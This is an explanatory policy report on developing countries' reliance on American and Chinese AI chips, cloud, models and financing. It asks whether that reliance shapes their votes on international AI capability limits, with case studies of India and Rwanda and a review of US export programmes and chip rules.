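# Dependence on American and Chinese AI technology and developing states' positions on AI limits

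## What is the claim about AI suppliers and votes on AI limits?

Most countries that use artificial intelligence buy it, or the means of running it, from companies in the United States or China. Governments and scientists have begun to discuss international limits on the most capable AI systems. Transformer reported in *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* that more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments in September 2025 to agree on "red lines" by the end of 2026. Developing countries want a larger role in setting such rules.

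Some observers suspect that buying AI technology from the United States and China undercuts efforts to give developing states a larger part in deciding AI limits. A government that gets its chips, computing and models from American or Chinese firms may hesitate to back a limit that the firms' home government dislikes. If many governments hesitate, including them adds votes but little disagreement, and the limit ends up close to the one the two powers would have set on their own.

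A *supplier state* is the United States or China when its firms provide another country's AI. A *client state* is a country that gets most of its AI from one or both of them. The term "client" does not imply obedience, because whether client states obey their suppliers is the open question.

### The AI stack

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* illustrates the layers behind an AI service with a farmer in Brazil who sends a chatbot a photograph of a diseased maize plant. The farmer uses only an application, which relies on a model that developers trained on data such as crop photographs and agronomy texts. The model runs on specialised chips in a data centre, possibly in another country. Together, these layers make up the *AI stack*. The World Bank counts five of them (applications, models, data, infrastructure and hardware) but acknowledges that there is no agreed number. For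 questions of dependence, it helps to list cloud services, meaning rented computing, separately from data centres.

Developers all over the world write applications, but few countries can produce the layers underneath. American firms design most of the chips for training AI, a Taiwanese company leads in making them, and the most advanced ones require machines that a single Dutch company sells for at least $220 million each. So neither the United States nor China owns every layer, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts their combined share of the computing power behind frontier AI at about ninety per cent.

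A *choke point* is a layer with so few providers that one of them can deny access. The US Commerce Department used one in June 2026, when it told the AI company Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used of the two did not return until 1 July.

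### What a threshold is

A *threshold* is the level of AI capability or risk at which a limit starts to apply. A lower threshold is stricter because it covers more models. The US government set one such threshold in a January 2025 export rule, which covered the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The next administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

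Counting operations measures danger only indirectly, and a threshold can also be based on a test. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test that British and American government institutes ran in July 2026, in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The strongest closed models finished six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run without the developer's permission), finished once in ten. A limit on any model that ever finishes would have covered Kimi K3 as well as the closed models, while a limit on models that finish at least half the time would have covered only the closed ones. The choice of threshold therefore determines whose products are restricted and which ones a client state may keep using.

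### Three kinds of international decision

A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The World Bank describes the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI as the first binding international treaty on AI. States outside Europe, including Peru and Mexico, have signed it. It requires its parties to keep AI compatible with human rights but lets them choose how.

Each of the 193 members of the UN General Assembly has one vote and none has a veto, but the Assembly's resolutions are generally recommendations, with political weight but no legal force, according to the Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025). An ordinary resolution needs a majority of the members present and voting. Recommendations on peace and security need two thirds, according to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly*, so how sponsors frame an AI limit could change how many votes they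 need. In November 2026 an Assembly committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, EconoTimes reported in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). That was a clear majority of the votes cast, but less than two thirds.

The Assembly often adopts AI resolutions without a vote. In 2024, for example, it adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI and development by consensus (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Consensus leaves no record of how each state would have voted, so it cannot show whether any state gave way to its AI supplier.

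Each government at a summit chooses whether to sign the declaration, so none can be outvoted. China signed the declaration of the 2025 Paris AI summit, and the United States did not.

Neither the convention nor the Paris declaration sets a capability threshold, so the claim about suppliers and votes is largely a forecast of decisions that states have not yet made.

### The argument in four premises

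The full argument uses two more terms. A state's *risk position* is where it says a threshold should lie, whether by vote, signature or statement. Its *own preference* is the position it would take if no supplier could reward or punish it.

1. Developing states depend on the supplier states for their AI stack.
2. The supplier states want a different threshold from the one their clients would choose on their own preference.
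3. Dependence moves the clients' risk positions towards the supplier's.
4. The decision rule gives those positions weight.

If all four hold, adding client states to the decision changes the threshold little.

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises work together. Three states set a threshold by majority vote. The two supplier states want 10²⁷ operations and a third rich state wants 10²⁶, so the limit is 10²⁷. Six client states then join, each of which prefers 10²⁵. If they vote for 10²⁵, they win six to three and the limit becomes a hundred times stricter. If they vote with the suppliers instead, eight of the nine states vote for 10²⁷ and the limit stays the same.

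If four of the six clients can run downloaded models on machines they already own, they are less dependent than they look and vote for 10²⁵. The other two still vote with the suppliers. The rich state's 10²⁶ then beats either alternative by five votes to four, so the limit is a tenth of what it was.

Even complete dependence could also have no effect on the vote, because a supplier may care more about the sale than about a vote in New York, and its clients may know this. In that case, all six would vote for 10²⁵ and win.

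But if the clients wanted 10²⁷ all along, the limit stays where it was, as the argument predicts, but dependence did not cause this, because the clients would have voted the same way even if they had their own chips.

The decision rule can make dependence irrelevant too. If the nine states need unanimity to tighten the limit, either supplier can block a limit below 10²⁷, however the clients vote. Similarly, if the clients write a limit of 10²⁵ into a treaty that the suppliers refuse to ratify, it will bind neither of the states where the frontier developers are.

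The argument can fail in two ways. If countries depend only slightly on their AI suppliers, or if their dependence doesn't affect how they vote, the conclusion is false and newcomers do shift the limit. If clients already agree with their suppliers, or the rule ignores clients, the conclusion may still be true, but dependence isn't the reason. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because helping a country find a second supplier frees its vote only if dependence on the first was constraining it.

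The second premise is about a different threshold, not necessarily a stricter one. Clients that preferred 10²⁸ would produce a tighter limit than they wanted by following their suppliers.

### Who has argued which part

The World Bank chapter *AI's Political Impact* comes closest to the third premise. It argues that where one country depends on another for trade, security and finance, these ties reinforce each other, and that the resulting power "need not be exercised or even articulated to be effective". However, the chapter applies this argument to technology choices, such as whose chips and cloud services to use, and does not extend it to votes on a threshold.

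Two of the chapter's examples do involve governments joining international agreements. One is the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms. States with close ties to the European Union tended to ratify it early, while states closer to the United States tended to ratify it late or not at all. The other is the Pax Silica Declaration, a 2025 American-led agreement on AI supply chains, whose signatories tend to rely on the United States for defence and trade. Few of them are developing countries, and the World Bank acknowledges that some may have signed for the investment. Neither example shows what these governments would have done without those ties.

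Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that dependence on the United States and China limits other countries' ability to shape AI standards and governance. It also observes that the UN's dialogue on AI cannot bind either power. This bears on the fourth premise, because clients may have a full say in a forum that has little influence.

Woodward and Rogoyski expect states to face conditions for continued access to models, such as limits on technology cooperation with China, security commitments or aligned procurement. They report that the United Arab Emirates has accepted terms of this kind. Their examples don't include votes on AI limits. A supplier could easily add that condition, but this is conjecture.

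The Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) describes a slower kind of influence. It presents the spread of American AI systems as a source of soft power, because the systems people use every day influence how they see the world. If that is right, a supplier could change what its clients want, and after some years they would agree with it without being pressured.

The evidence on the second premise is mixed. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China supported rule-making through the UN. The two suppliers thus disagreed about who should decide, but this doesn't show how strict a limit either would want. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI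 at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that a year later Finland and Norway launched a call for testing the most advanced models before release, which 22 leaders supported by Norway's count. Neither the United States nor China joined. But Nigeria's vice president told the General Assembly that same week, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Developing states do not share a single preference that dependence could suppress.

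The third premise is also disputed. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India and finds them delaying commitments, siding selectively with the United States and China, and mediating between them. But these countries have considerable technology of their own, so their room for manoeuvre is a poor guide to that of a state that rents nearly all its technology.

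### Missing seats and missing expertise

People often confuse this argument with two other complaints about AI governance. One is that poor states are left out of the groups that work on it. The World Bank cites a UN count of seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN system. Seven rich countries belonged to all of them, and 118 countries, mostly developing ones, belonged to none. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was referring to this kind of exclusion when she told the General Assembly that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape".

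People who want to give developing states the seats they lack in AI rule-making generally expect the rules to change as a result. If the argument from dependence is right, the rules will hardly change. A government can believe both that it has been shut out and that it would not speak freely if let in, but only the first belief gives it a reason to expect much from admission.

The other complaint is that developing countries lack expertise. In a World Bank survey, 43 per cent of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, against 15 per cent in high-income countries. Developing countries also supply only a third of the members of the main international committee on AI standards. A ministry without specialists may have no view on whether 10²⁶ operations is a sensible limit. It might stay silent, copy a neighbour or choose badly,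 but a lack of expertise alone would not push it towards its supplier's figure.

The two can overlap in practice. The World Bank notes that officials who lack specialists sometimes ask technology companies to explain the technology. A client state could then repeat its supplier's view because its officials believe it, rather than because they fear punishment. In that case, training the officials might change how the state votes, but a second source of chips would not.

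## How dependent are developing states, and how easily could they switch?

The argument's first premise is that developing states depend on the United States and China for their AI stack. A country's dependence on a supplier consists of how much it buys from that supplier and how badly it would suffer if the supplier stopped selling. A government that buys everything from one firm but could move to another within a week has little reason to fear the first firm's home government.

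Even dependence is hard to measure, because hardly anybody publishes market shares for developing countries alone. Many of the figures below therefore include rich countries.

### Chips

American dominance is most complete in chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. It found American-designed processors in every AI project whose chips could be identified. Most projects did not disclose which chips they use, and the data stop in the third quarter of 2024, so the study may have missed some Chinese chips, and others may have been installed since.

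China has had trouble supplying itself with AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes this to its inability to make or import the machines that print the finest circuits. CSIS's *An Open Door* reports that of 22 models Chinese labs developed on their own in 2025, they trained only two on Chinese chips. The Carnegie Endowment expected China to export AI chips once it could make competitive ones in volume. A Chinese alternative does exist. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists a system that links up to 384 of Huawei's Ascend chips.

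Developing countries supply almost none of their own AI chips. Malaysia has come closest to supplying its own. After decades of assembling and packaging chips for others, it produced its first home-designed AI chip in August 2025, the World Bank reports.

### Data centres

Richardson and colleagues also recorded which companies operate the data centres. They weighted the projects by investment, as a rough stand-in for computing power.

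| Operator's nationality | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American firms run fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for about half the investment, so their projects are larger on average. Most of the Chinese 5 per cent is in China itself, and Chinese firms' operations abroad make up only about 1 per cent. But Richardson and colleagues warn that public information on Chinese investment is poor, and more than a third of all the investment is in projects whose operator they could not identify.

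Shares of investment are also a poor guide to votes at the UN, because an expensive data centre in Germany counts for far more than a cheap one in Zambia. The number of countries is a better guide. Richardson and colleagues found American but no Chinese operators in 26 countries, and Chinese but no American operators in eight, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. Only five countries had both: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia.

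The operator's nationality matters because governments claim authority over their own companies abroad. Both the United States and China have laws that make their firms hand over data wherever they store it. About 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American firms also run 48 per cent of the capacity elsewhere, the United States would have some legal claim on about 76 per cent of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). This is a rough estimate, and a legal claim is weaker than control because the company has to cooperate and the host government may object.

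### Cloud services

A country without suitable data centres can rent computing from a cloud provider, but usually only from abroad. Researchers at the University of Oxford counted the cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres) of nine large providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips, and these were in just 33 countries. Brazil was the only one in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. Nine of the 33 had only hardware suited to running models, not to training them.

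Deloitte's *Tech sovereignty* cites University of Oxford research that found American and Chinese companies manage 90 per cent of AI computing. The research covered nine very large companies, six of them American or Chinese, so it was likely to produce a high figure. The Oxford researchers acknowledge that they missed smaller local providers, which may matter a good deal in their home markets. Deloitte expects the share managed by companies from other countries to rise from 10 per cent to 20 per cent by 2030.

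The cloud market is more contested than the chip market. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes Microsoft expanding in South Africa, Kenya and Indonesia while Huawei and Alibaba sell cloud computing across South-East Asia, the Middle East and Africa.

### Models

Wang and Siler-Evans (2026), in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, tracked visits from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot websites. In August 2025 the American sites received about 93 per cent of the visits. But the Chinese share passed 20 per cent in 11 countries, and Chinese models gained most in developing countries and in countries with close political and economic ties to China.

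Counts of website visits leave out people who use a phone app, companies whose software calls a model automatically, and anybody who runs a downloaded model. The last omission probably leads to an undercount of Chinese models, since many are open-weight. Microsoft makes its own estimates from data that its products collect. It put the Chinese developer DeepSeek's share at 11 to 14 per cent in countries such as Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger, according to Republic World (2026). Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's popularity in Africa partly to partnerships with firms such as Huawei.

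All countries other than the United States and China together produced fewer than ten significant AI models in 2025, according to a Stanford University count that Cai and Guan cite.

These are shares of a market that is still small in poorer countries. In the first quarter of 2026, 15.4 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global South (roughly, the developing countries) used generative AI, against 27.5 per cent in the richer North, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

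### Financing and trade

The data on financing are the weakest. Richardson and colleagues found that the American government sponsored 0.8 per cent of the projects they studied and Chinese state bodies just over 1 per cent, while host governments sponsored far more. These figures exclude investment by foreign companies and predate the American programme of July 2025 for exporting complete AI packages. Cai and Guan report that private AI investment worldwide was $344.7 billion in 2025, of which the United States accounted for $285.9 billion and China for $12.4 billion. These totals indicate which countries can afford to build, but not who pays for data centres in places such as Nairobi.

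A supplier can also have leverage over a country through ordinary trade. The World Bank chapter *AI's Political Impact* reports that the developing countries of Latin America and the Caribbean sent 45.3 per cent of their goods exports to the United States in 2024. Those of East Asia and the Pacific, excluding China, sent 18 or 19 per cent to the United States and a similar share to China. Sub-Saharan Africa sent less than a tenth to the United States. A typical African country may therefore use American chips and chatbots while selling little to America, whereas Mexico has reason to worry about both its access to American technology and its exports. In several other regions, the largest customer is the European Union rather than either AI supplier.

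### What it takes to leave

People change chatbots easily. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese chatbots' share of visits in Wang and Siler-Evans's data rose from 3 to 13 per cent in two months. Most of that gain was gone by August. Most users were on free services, so they had no contract to break and nothing to rebuild.

A tax authority that has built AI into its daily work would find it harder to switch. Its programmers have written software around one provider's tools, its data are in that provider's format, and its staff know that system. It may also have committed to several years of use in return for a discount. Changing chips adds work, because much AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and engineers have to adapt that software before it runs well on a Huawei chip. Cai and Guan observe that foreign technology firms create such dependence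 through data standards and platform design, and propose contract clauses against it.

The World Bank adds that the largest firms increasingly sell several layers together. This makes AI cheaper and easier to adopt, since a rural clinic can buy a working diagnostic tool without assembling the parts. But to switch, the clinic has to replace all the parts at once, and a seller of bundles can shut out rivals that offer only one layer.

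The price of the AI is often a small part of the cost of switching. Between late 2022 and late 2024, the price of processing a million tokens (fragments of text) at the level of the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 to $0.07. The larger expense is rebuilding the systems that use the AI, and reliable estimates of that cost for a developing country's government are lacking.

The time a country has to prepare may matter more than the money. With three years' notice, a ministry could switch suppliers for almost anything except advanced chips. If it had only a day's notice, it would immediately lose access to closed models and rented computing, as Anthropic's foreign users lost their models in June 2026. Chips are the hardest layer to replace, but a country that already owns some can keep running them after the seller stops selling. A chip embargo would therefore hurt slowly, as the country went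 without upgrades and spare parts.

Moving servers inside a country's borders offers only partial protection. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all market "sovereign" AI products. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products give governments more control over infrastructure and data, but often change the form of their dependence without ending it.

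### Open-weight models

A downloaded model is the simplest protection against a cut-off, because the company or lab that made it cannot take it back. Developers can also adapt it to local needs at modest cost. The World Bank's list of open models includes some from Lelapa AI, India's Sarvam AI and Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, as well as from large American and Chinese companies.

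A country without its own data centres may download a Chinese model and run it on a rented American cloud, which shifts its dependence from the model to the cloud provider. Cai and Guan note that most developers of "open" models publish the weights but not the training data, so users can adjust a model but not fully audit it. They also note that licences differ. DeepSeek's is permissive, while Meta's licence for its Llama models restricts commercial applications with more than 700 million monthly users, a threshold few companies in poor countries will reach.

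The supply of new open models may also shrink. The World Bank reports that developers released 56 per cent of "notable" new models openly in 2020 and about 40 per cent in 2025. Meta, once the leading American source of open models, launched its Muse Spark model as a closed product. Older models remain available, but they become less useful as better ones appear, especially for cyberdefence and fraud detection, where attackers use the latest tools.

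How much this dependence matters depends on how a government uses AI. The World Bank finds that governments in lower-income countries overwhelmingly use predictive AI, for purposes such as early warning and satellite mapping. These systems can often run on a laptop with free software and local data. CSIS makes a similar point about small language models, which it estimates use less than a fifth of the energy of large ones. A weather service that relies on such tools could keep working through a dispute with either supplier, unlike a ministry that had handed its casework to the newest closed model.

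### Mixing suppliers

Many governments combine suppliers. Cai and Guan describe a common pattern in which a country models its data-protection law on Europe's, buys cloud and model services from American firms, and gets Chinese help with its digital infrastructure. Whether combining suppliers makes a country safer depends on how it does so.

Buying from both American and Chinese suppliers protects a government from a cutoff only if one supplier can replace the other. A government that runs a Chinese model in an American cloud and needs regular updates to the model depends on both suppliers, and either can disrupt the service. If it instead has accounts with an American and a Chinese cloud and can run its software on both, neither cloud provider can shut it down alone.

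Duplication costs more, and the two systems have to be compatible. *AI's Political Impact* recommends diversifying within each layer for this reason, and warns that parts from different countries may not work together or may bring conflicting regulations. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) recommends much the same approach, which it calls "managed interdependence", in which governments map their dependence layer by layer, then use standards and procurement rules to keep their software portable. The report comes from two think tanks, Brookings and CEPS, whose donors include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. These companies would lose business if countries built their own systems, though independent sources reach similar conclusions.

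A country can hardly diversify its chip suppliers while American designs are so far ahead. A later section discusses how competition between two suppliers affects a client's bargaining power.

### Domestic computing and the development trap

A country could also build its own AI stack, but the World Bank argues in *AI’s Political Impact* that this can become a development trap.

A national data centre often does not make a state independent, because it still needs foreign chips and software. If a foreign company runs the cloud, that company's home government may be able to access the data.

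Building a national data centre also creates political trouble at home. Data centres use a lot of land, power and water, and residents have protested against them in Malaysia, Brazil and Mexico. A private developer that meets resistance can go elsewhere, but a government that has promised a national data centre has to face the protests or abandon the project at public expense. Delays and other setbacks are fairly common in any case. Richardson and colleagues found them in 12 per cent of the projects they studied, including 30 per cent of those in Pakistan and 21 per cent of those in Nigeria.

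The third reason for the trap is that AI gets cheaper with scale, so each country that leaves the common market to build alone gives up some of the savings from sharing. As more countries leave, each pays more for its own stack, with money taken from schools and hospitals. Small countries lose the most because they have the least scale of their own, while the American and Chinese giants keep selling to everyone. Most governments already can't match the sums involved. The World Bank projects that five American companies will invest more than $750 billion in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output.

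The argument is convincing against full self-sufficiency, which Tanner and colleagues also consider infeasible for almost any country. But a state that wants to vote freely may not need self-sufficiency. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that several states share a deliberately small reserve of computing power. States would keep using the foreign stack, but the reserve is meant to make their dependence "reversible", so that a supplier cannot simply ignore the rules they set. Sharing the machines would also avoid much of the duplication that worries the World Bank.

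Whether such a reserve would work depends on what it has to keep running. A few thousand chips might support a region's hospitals and tax offices on open-weight models for months, but not every business that had come to rely on a frontier model. The chips would also be American for now, so the reserve's members would have to buy them before any dispute began.

Pooling is also difficult because members have to agree on who pays, where to put the machines and who gets priority in a crisis. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware is viable only if a coalition of middle powers agrees on standards and combines its purchasing power. Cai and Guan observe that the countries most in need of collective action are the least able to pay for it. The proposed $60 billion Africa AI Fund is an attempt to reach the necessary scale,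 but it is less than a tenth of what the five American companies plan to spend in one year.

The World Bank's "middle path" includes open models and coalitions of like-minded countries, so it disagrees with Portulans mainly about how much hardware to buy. The Bank also warns against exaggerating geopolitics, since many countries lack the electricity, internet connections and skills to use the AI already available. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than controlling it. A government with a limited budget may reasonably spend it on power lines and accept some dependence.

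### India and Rwanda

India and Rwanda both import their advanced chips and use foreign models, but they would fare very differently if a supplier cut them off.

India has alternatives in most other layers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all run cloud regions there, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. All four are American, so they compete on price but answer to the same government. However, Richardson and colleagues also found more than $10 billion of existing or planned Indian data-centre projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. India has domestic model developers, and its programmers are more active in AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub than those of any rich country except the United States. It has the second-largest number of leading AI researchers and inventors in the World Bank's data, about 50,000, though more leave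 than arrive. India could run much of its AI without American or Chinese permission, at least until it needed new chips. Its market is also large enough that losing it would hurt American firms.

Rwanda has far fewer alternatives. The Oxford census found no AI-equipped cloud region in Africa outside South Africa, so a Rwandan company that needs a lot of computing power will probably rent it abroad. Rwanda's market is too small for its loss to matter much to a supplier. The country mines 16 per cent of the world's tantalum, a metal used in components for advanced chips, but the World Bank finds that raw materials rarely give a country much leverage unless it can also process them.

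Only about 32 per cent of Rwandans use the internet, according to figures Cai and Guan cite, so few people or offices can yet rely on AI heavily enough for a cut-off to cause a crisis. Rwanda has fewer alternatives than India, but for now it also has less to lose. Its position would worsen if its public services came to depend on rented AI before it had a fallback.

Other developing countries differ just as much. Cai and Guan sort them into four types by what they can do and what they want from AI governance. India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have the means to pursue autonomy and propose their own rules. The South-East Asian states balance outside rules against one another through their regional association. Most African Union members put development first. The small island states of the Pacific and the Caribbean work largely through regional and international bodies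 and borrow those bodies' templates. Cai and Guan doubt that such a varied group will act as a third pole beside the two powers, and expect looser cooperation on particular issues, such as affordable computing.

Despite its size, India has one vote in the General Assembly. Africa has 54, most of them held by countries whose position is closer to Rwanda's than to India's.

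## What do American and Chinese AI packages offer, and what do they ask in return?

A country with as few alternatives as Rwanda often has to accept a supplier's terms or go without the technology. If American or Chinese deals openly required buyers to back the supplier's view on AI limits, that could settle much of the argument about whether suppliers influence buyers' votes, without a search for subtler forms of pressure.

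The main American export rules contain no such requirement, but they do contain many other conditions, most of which serve to keep American technology out of Chinese hands. China competes mainly on price and loans. Its loans usually come with few written conditions, though China may expect political favours in return.

### The American export programme

The American programme began with Executive Order 14320, which President Trump issued on 23 July 2025. *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, gives its aims as advancing American leadership in AI and making other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The Commerce Department launched the programme that October. Companies form consortia, and each consortium designs a *full-stack export package* that covers every layer of the AI stack. The department chooses the packages it considers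 in the national interest. American officials then offer these to foreign governments and companies from what the department calls a "menu".

Companies submitted 78 applications between April and June 2026, according to *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), from the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration. On 16 November the department named the first 33 consortia in what it was by then calling the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). The new name does not imply a new kind of product. For example, the software company Salesforce is offering its own cloud system, data tools from Informatica, and AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026).

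Nineteen companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, lead the 33 consortia. Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) points out that selection gives a consortium access to government support but no export contract, so it still has to find a buyer.

On 30 November the department opened a second route, for groups that companies form for a single deal. These groups need to supply only the layers the deal requires. A government that already has a data centre could buy models and security from an American group without buying the rest, so the World Bank's worry about bundles applies less to such deals.

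### Who may supply a package

The detailed rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Each package must cover five layers:

1. AI hardware and related infrastructure, including chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
2. systems for preparing and labelling data
3. AI models
4. cybersecurity for the models
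5. applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

A consortium must be able to supply all five, though a buyer may take fewer.

The lead company must be American. For hardware, the department looks for at least 51 per cent American content, measured by the value that comes from manufacturing in the United States. Under the notice, a package that reaches this threshold is presumed to have enough American content. Reaching it could be difficult because a Taiwanese company leads in making the most advanced chips, but a package that falls short may still qualify.

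The ownership rules for models are stricter. Americans must own and control at least 51 per cent of any company that owns a model in the package. An open-weight model meets the ownership rules if an American-owned company adapts, secures and supports it. So an American company could build a package around a European open-weight model, but not a Chinese one, because the department refuses any consortium that includes an open-weight model from a "country of concern", a category in American law that includes China.

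The notice also bars companies from those countries, or under their majority ownership, from joining as members, subcontractors or local partners. This can exclude companies in the buyer's own country. Suppose Zambia's government chooses an American package and wants a company in Lusaka to install it. If Chinese investors own 60 per cent of that company, the consortium has to find another installer. The rules apply only to what goes into the package, so they do not stop the government from buying a separate system from Huawei.

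If the Commerce Secretary names a foreign company a "national champion", it can play a larger part by supplying the models or the largest share of the hardware, but only in a package for its home country. An Indian developer with this status could supply the model for a package sold in India but not for one sold in Kenya. The exception therefore mainly helps countries that already have AI companies.

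### Government support and its limits

US officials may introduce a chosen consortium to foreign governments, argue for its bid, review its export licence applications sooner and refer it to federal lenders. Applicants can also say which kinds of help they want, such as loans, loan guarantees, investment or insurance against political risk. But the notice doesn't guarantee any of this support or the export licence itself, so a buyer cannot assume that a package comes with cheap credit.

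American lenders also have limited money for such deals. The US Export-Import Bank, which finances purchases of American goods, authorised $8.4 billion in 2024, compared with the World Bank's $117.5 billion, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The Export-Import Bank has a special programme for competing with China in ten sectors, including AI, but 88 per cent of the programme's support between 2020 and 2023 went to renewable energy and wireless communications. The bank also generally requires 51 per cent American content, which exporters find hard to achieve when their supply chains cross many countries. Income limits restrict where the government's other main lender, the Development Finance Corporation, can invest.

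Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the government should run the programme as economic statecraft rather than use it to approve deals that companies would make anyway. This choice affects how much leverage the programme creates, because a government can threaten to withdraw a cheap loan that a buyer could not get elsewhere, but has much less to threaten with if it contributed only an introduction and a place on the programme's menu.

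Supporters of the programme also hope it will build influence more gradually, through the spread of American standards. William Kimmitt, the Commerce Department's under secretary for international trade, wants the next generation of AI infrastructure to rest on "American technology, standards, and values", in the words of an International Trade Administration press release. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* predicts that American standards for using and developing AI will spread with the technology. The Carnegie Endowment adds that American standards in foreign systems would give Washington a say when other states write rules on data security, privacy and model safety.

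American standards could eventually affect AI limits, since a ministry whose systems follow them has a practical reason to write compatible rules. However, the standards named in the export programme are about cybersecurity, such as protecting a system from intruders. A country could adopt all of them and still support a limit of 10²⁵ operations.

### Pax Silica

The United States is also organising its partners through Pax Silica, which covers AI supply chains from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Later members include Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, India, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay, the Philippines, Qatar and the United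 Arab Emirates. No African state has joined, so the declaration does not include the largest group of developing-country votes at the UN.

Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies* reports that the first signatories intend to look for joint investments and build "trusted" technology, including cables, data centres and AI models. They also intend to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure from undue access or control by countries of concern. A member that took the second aim seriously would hesitate to let Huawei build its government cloud.

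The direct benefits of Pax Silica membership are modest so far. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the United States committed $50 million in foreign assistance and announced Pax Pass, a platform for moving valuable AI supply-chain products between members. The $50 million is less than a quarter of the price of one of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Membership may be worth more for attracting private investment or staying on good terms with Washington.

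In November 2026, ten states made a narrower commitment in the San Francisco Declaration, backing stronger efforts against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

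### Licences for American chips

The export programme mostly regulates sellers. Export controls constrain buyers most, by limiting who may receive advanced American chips and what they may do with them.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US government cited the risk of diversion, meaning that buyers there might pass the chips on to China.

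The rule exempts many shipments to companies headquartered in the United States. An American cloud provider can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, as long as the exporter reports the shipment, while a Malaysian company must wait for a licence to get the same chips. This gives Malaysia a reason to rent computing power from American companies instead of owning it, which would make its access easier to cut off.

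A second part of the rule applies worldwide. It requires a licence for advanced chips intended for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. A large AI data centre holds many times that number.

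A data centre in Brazil could therefore rent a few hundred H100s to a Chinese company without meeting the threshold, but a few thousand would meet it. Its owners could not avoid the rule by splitting the chips between linked sites, because it counts them together. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports.

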